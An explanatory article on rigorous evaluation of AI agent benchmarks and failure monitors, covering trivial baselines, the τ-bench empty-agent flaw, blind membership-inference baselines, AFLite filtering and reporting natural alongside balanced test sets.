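Checking on a large scale is expensive. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which agents carry out errands across simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Slack. About 300 annotators wrote the tasks, and a quality-control team of about 60 at a second company checked them. Human reviewers agreed with 92% to 100% of the language model judges' verdicts in the samples they reviewed.

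### The reference rules to report

Seven reference rules cover most of the simple explanations for a good score. The table gives their success rates in the invoice task when the fraudulent invoice is equally likely to appear at any step.

| Rule | Result in the invoice task | What the comparison can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0% | Interventions cost more than they gain |
| Always act | 100%, with 100 requests | Asking every time would be better |
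| Random, at the method's own rate | 10% | The number of requests explains the result, whatever their timing |
| Timer | 10% | Elapsed time is enough |
| Length rule | 10% if all invoices are equally long | The size of the input or output is enough |
| Inverted score | Below 10% if the original score is informative | The metric favours alarms that point the wrong way |
| Oracle | 100%, with one request | No better result was possible |

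A method should beat the first six baselines in the list. The oracle should clearly beat the method, since otherwise the evaluation has no room to distinguish the method from its rivals. If an alarm triggers a second attempt, the list should also include a plain re-run as a placebo.

Whether a method beats the two constant rules depends on the penalty for each request. Suppose stopping the fraud scores 1 and each request subtracts 0.005. Asking every time then scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, slightly more than the 0.45 scored by a method that makes ten requests and succeeds half the time. If each request subtracts 0.02, asking every time scores −1, the method 0.30, and never asking 0. The choice of a single penalty can therefore favour almost any policy, so it is safer to report results for several, as Danesh and colleagues did in YRC-Bench.

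The inverted score adds nothing to a comparison of AUROCs, because without ties its AUROC is always 1 minus the original. It is useful for alarms with thresholds and penalties. In *RESCUE*, for example, the reversed robot monitor beat random alarms.

Researchers should give the simple rules the same calibration data as the learned methods and choose all settings without using the final test results. When there are only 20 robot runs, setting some aside leaves few for testing. When Li and colleagues checked FIPER's settings, they chose them on one half of the test runs and scored them on the other, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. Every run counted once towards the final score, although each choice of settings used only half the data.

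An evaluation of alarms should also penalize late alarms, measuring the delay from the moment something goes wrong. People have to mark that moment, and they may disagree about, for example, when a robot's grip began to fail. The delay should include the time the monitor takes to compute its score. If that takes two seconds, an alarm based on an image arrives at least two seconds after the image was taken.

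Evaluators should fix the rules for the comparison before anyone sees the results, including the main metric, the smallest difference that would matter and the minimum number of cases. Li and colleagues recorded a digital fingerprint of each original audit plan before reading the metrics, so that later changes would be detectable.

Even a careful plan can fail to specify how to handle ties. In the audit of FIPER, the timer's score exactly equaled its own time-varying threshold at every step, so tiny rounding errors set off false alarms. A rule for ties was added after the results were seen, and the audit discloses this and keeps both versions of the figures.

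### Agents that do nothing

The first rule in the table takes the least compute to run, and it exposed a serious flaw in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks.

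Some simulated customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct result in these cases is an unchanged database, which is also the result if the agent does nothing.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) later tested the retail tasks and found that an empty run passed five of the 115. The researchers ran the official scoring program on recorded runs, so the test required no model calls. The program did detect real errors, as the score of a successful run fell from 1 to 0 when they corrupted a single database entry.

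Princeton University's HAL leaderboard now offers two versions of the airline tasks. According to *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 original tasks have known faults in their grading or instructions. *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes the version with the other 26. Its examples of faults are wrong answer keys, answers that contradict the airline's policy, ambiguous requests and dates in the past.

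None of these is the problem that an agent can pass tasks by doing nothing. If the empty agent passes 19 of the original 50 tasks (38%), it could pass between 0% and 73% of the cleaned set, depending on which tasks HAL removed. Evaluators therefore have to rerun the trivial rules after every revision. The top verified score on the original tasks in *TAU-bench Airline* is 56%, only 18 points above the empty agent's.

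A designer could repair such tasks by pairing each forbidden request with a nearly identical permitted one and giving credit only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that does nothing or agrees to everything would then fail every pair.

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for agent benchmarks. Its items include a program that can solve every task, to prove that the tasks are possible, and the results of trivial agents. SWE-bench Verified, WebArena, MLE-bench and τ-bench had all been published without trivial-agent results.

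They also used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. In one kind of attack, the agent makes the database pause and learns its contents from the delay. The scoring program gave credit whenever the pause command appeared in the database log, even if the command had never run. This flaw alone had inflated the agents' performance by 32.5%. Agents also passed one type of attack suspiciously often in trial runs, which revealed another flaw. Correcting it lowered their success rates by 10%.

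Yang and colleagues assessed MultiVerse against the same checklist and counted 28 of the 33 applicable items as met. An agent that does nothing passed none of the tasks they tried it on. Every task comes with a working solution, and the best combination of model and software succeeds 70.0% of the time, so there is still room for improvement.

Their tasks also limit what an agent can gain by constantly asking for help. Some require a fact that only the user knows, such as the preferred time for a dinner. A simulated user answers direct questions about that fact but refuses to provide information the agent could look up itself.

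Annotators kept a task only if a randomly chosen reference model had failed it without guidance. This removes easy tasks, but it probably puts the reference models at a disadvantage against models that were not used in the selection.

### Guessing the training data without the model

Membership inference means deciding whether a text or image was part of a model's training data. Researchers use it to look for copyrighted material or leaked test questions. An attack normally queries the model, for example to check whether it assigns the text unusually high probability. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) shows that blind rules, which never query the model, beat the best published attack on all eight datasets tested.

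In WikiMIA, the training texts are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and the other texts are about events from 2023 onwards. A rule that checks whether the latest date in a text is before 2023 identified 52.3% of the training texts at a false-alarm rate of 5%, while the best attack with access to a model identified 43.2%. This date rule is trivial in the sense used here. Most of the other blind baselines are stronger than a trivial rule because they learned from labelled examples which words or characters to look for, but they still contain no information about the model.

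The next table gives the share of training items identified, at a false-alarm rate of 5% for WikiMIA and 1% for the others.

| Dataset | Best attack | Best blind baseline | What gave the training items away |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 43.2% | 94.7% | Dates and vocabulary |
| Project Gutenberg books | 18.8% | 55.1% | Mainly the format of the preface |
| LAION-MI (images with captions) | 2.5% | 8.9% | Characters that a translation program never produces |
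| Research papers from adjacent months | 2.5% | 2.7% | Words from passing research topics |

The last three datasets were meant to exclude the obvious differences. The Gutenberg set used only books first published between 1850 and 1910. But Project Gutenberg had changed the format of its prefaces between adding the two groups of books. For example, links ended in ".htm" in the older files and ".html" in the newer ones.

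For LAION-MI, the designers translated the foreign captions into English, then selected items that a classifier could not easily tell apart. The two groups matched on average, but a few captions still contained characters that revealed their origin, which is enough to affect results at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Das and colleagues therefore recommend a random split made before training. The Pile, a large text collection, has an official test set made this way. For DataComp, a newer collection of images and text, researchers trained models on random samples from a larger pool. If the researchers also filtered the sample before training, an evaluator has to apply the same filter to the texts the model did not see.

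A random split balances every cue on average, including those nobody has thought of. Putting the fraudulent invoice at a random position does the same for timing only, so a telltale mark on the invoice could still give it away. A random split also has to be made before training, so it can't repair a test for a commercial model whose training data is secret. For such models, Das and colleagues see stricter filtering as a possible alternative, provided that every attack is compared with strong blind baselines.

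### Filtering out predictable questions

Adversarial filtering removes the items that a classifier can predict from cues in the data. An influential version, AFLite, first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), where it helped to build a set of commonsense problems. As described by Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, it works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a language model on a small part of the data, use it to convert each remaining item into a list of numbers, and discard the part used for fine-tuning.
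2. Split the remaining items at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on one part and test it on the other.
3. Give each item a predictability score, the share of its tests in which the classifier got it right. An item with 45 correct predictions in 50 tests scores 0.9.
4. Remove a batch of items with the highest scores, provided they exceed a threshold, and return to step 2. Stop when the set reaches its target size or too few items exceed the threshold.

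The repetition is necessary because removing one group of items changes which of the others are predictable.

Filtering SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for natural language inference, lowered model accuracy from 92% to 62%, while human performance remained high. Part of this drop results from the method itself, because the filter removes the items that are easy to classify from a strong model's features.

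The better evidence that AFLite removed shortcuts comes from comparing its filtered data with a random subset of the same size, about a third of the full dataset. One outside test contains pairs of sentences that share their words, but the second does not follow from the first. Models trained on the filtered third got 94.1% right, compared with 56.6% for the random third and 88.4% for all the data. The filtered data did not give the best results on every outside test.

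Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, apply the idea to questions about images and videos. They train a language model on the text of four fifths of the test questions and then test it on the remaining fifth, without any images. On VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of filmed rooms, this training raised the blind model's score from 24.7 to 42.7. Some of the patterns were simple; for example, the answer to more than half of the counting questions was "2".

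The same check found almost nothing to learn in MMMU, a set of exam-style questions with images. Yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the images, presumably from general knowledge. Designers therefore need to run blind tests both with and without training.

A designer of failure tests could copy this check by training a small classifier on all the listed cues together, such as step count, length and task. The classifier would find combinations of cues that a timer or a length rule alone would miss.

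Brown and colleagues then removed 54% of the VSI-Bench questions with hand-written filters. For a model fine-tuned on similar questions, the score without video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and the score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap between the two scores grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. An automatic filter modelled on AFLite widened the gap less, to between 14.1 and 14.7.

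The filters also changed what the benchmark measures. They removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore released the filtered set as a separate test instead of replacing the original.

### A balanced version and a natural version

Releasing both a natural and a balanced version of a test also answers a common objection to balancing, that removing natural cues makes the test less like deployment. A monitor that makes good use of elapsed time, for example, should get credit for it. The natural version keeps the cues as they occur in practice, and the balanced version measures what a method can do without them.

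Suppose half of all fraudulent invoices arrive in the last ten steps. A timer succeeds 50% of the time on the natural version. Method A scores 55% there and 12% on the balanced version, and method B scores 48% on both. If the fraudsters keep their habits, A is the best of the three, but the timer is nearly as good and takes almost no work to build. B is the safer choice if the fraudsters are likely to change their timing once the company starts checking late invoices. If a report included only one of the two versions, the operator would not see that there was a decision to make.

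The natural version is also necessary because balanced sets do not show the real failure rate. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of failures and raises false alarms in 10% of successes. In a set with equal numbers of each, 89% of its alarms are correct. If 2% of real runs fail, only 14% of its alarms are correct. An evaluator could calculate the 14% figure from the balanced set if its cases were typical, but matching tends to remove typical cases, such as questions that a model always gets wrong.

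The natural version needs many more runs, because collecting 50 failures at a failure rate of 2% takes about 2,500 runs. When each run needs a physical robot, an evaluator may have to accept a wide interval for the share of failures caught, or collect extra failures separately and reweight them.

Filtering against known rules leaves unknown ones in place, as it did in LAION-MI. Reporting two versions doesn't solve this, because an unknown cue may be present in both. Random assignment helps when the designer controls how the test is built. A hidden test set, such as the 400 tasks that Yang and colleagues keep back, makes it harder for developers to tune their methods to a cue but doesn't remove the cue. Designers can also publish the recorded runs and the score of every case so that others can try new rules later without rerunning the models, as happened with τ-bench's retail tasks.
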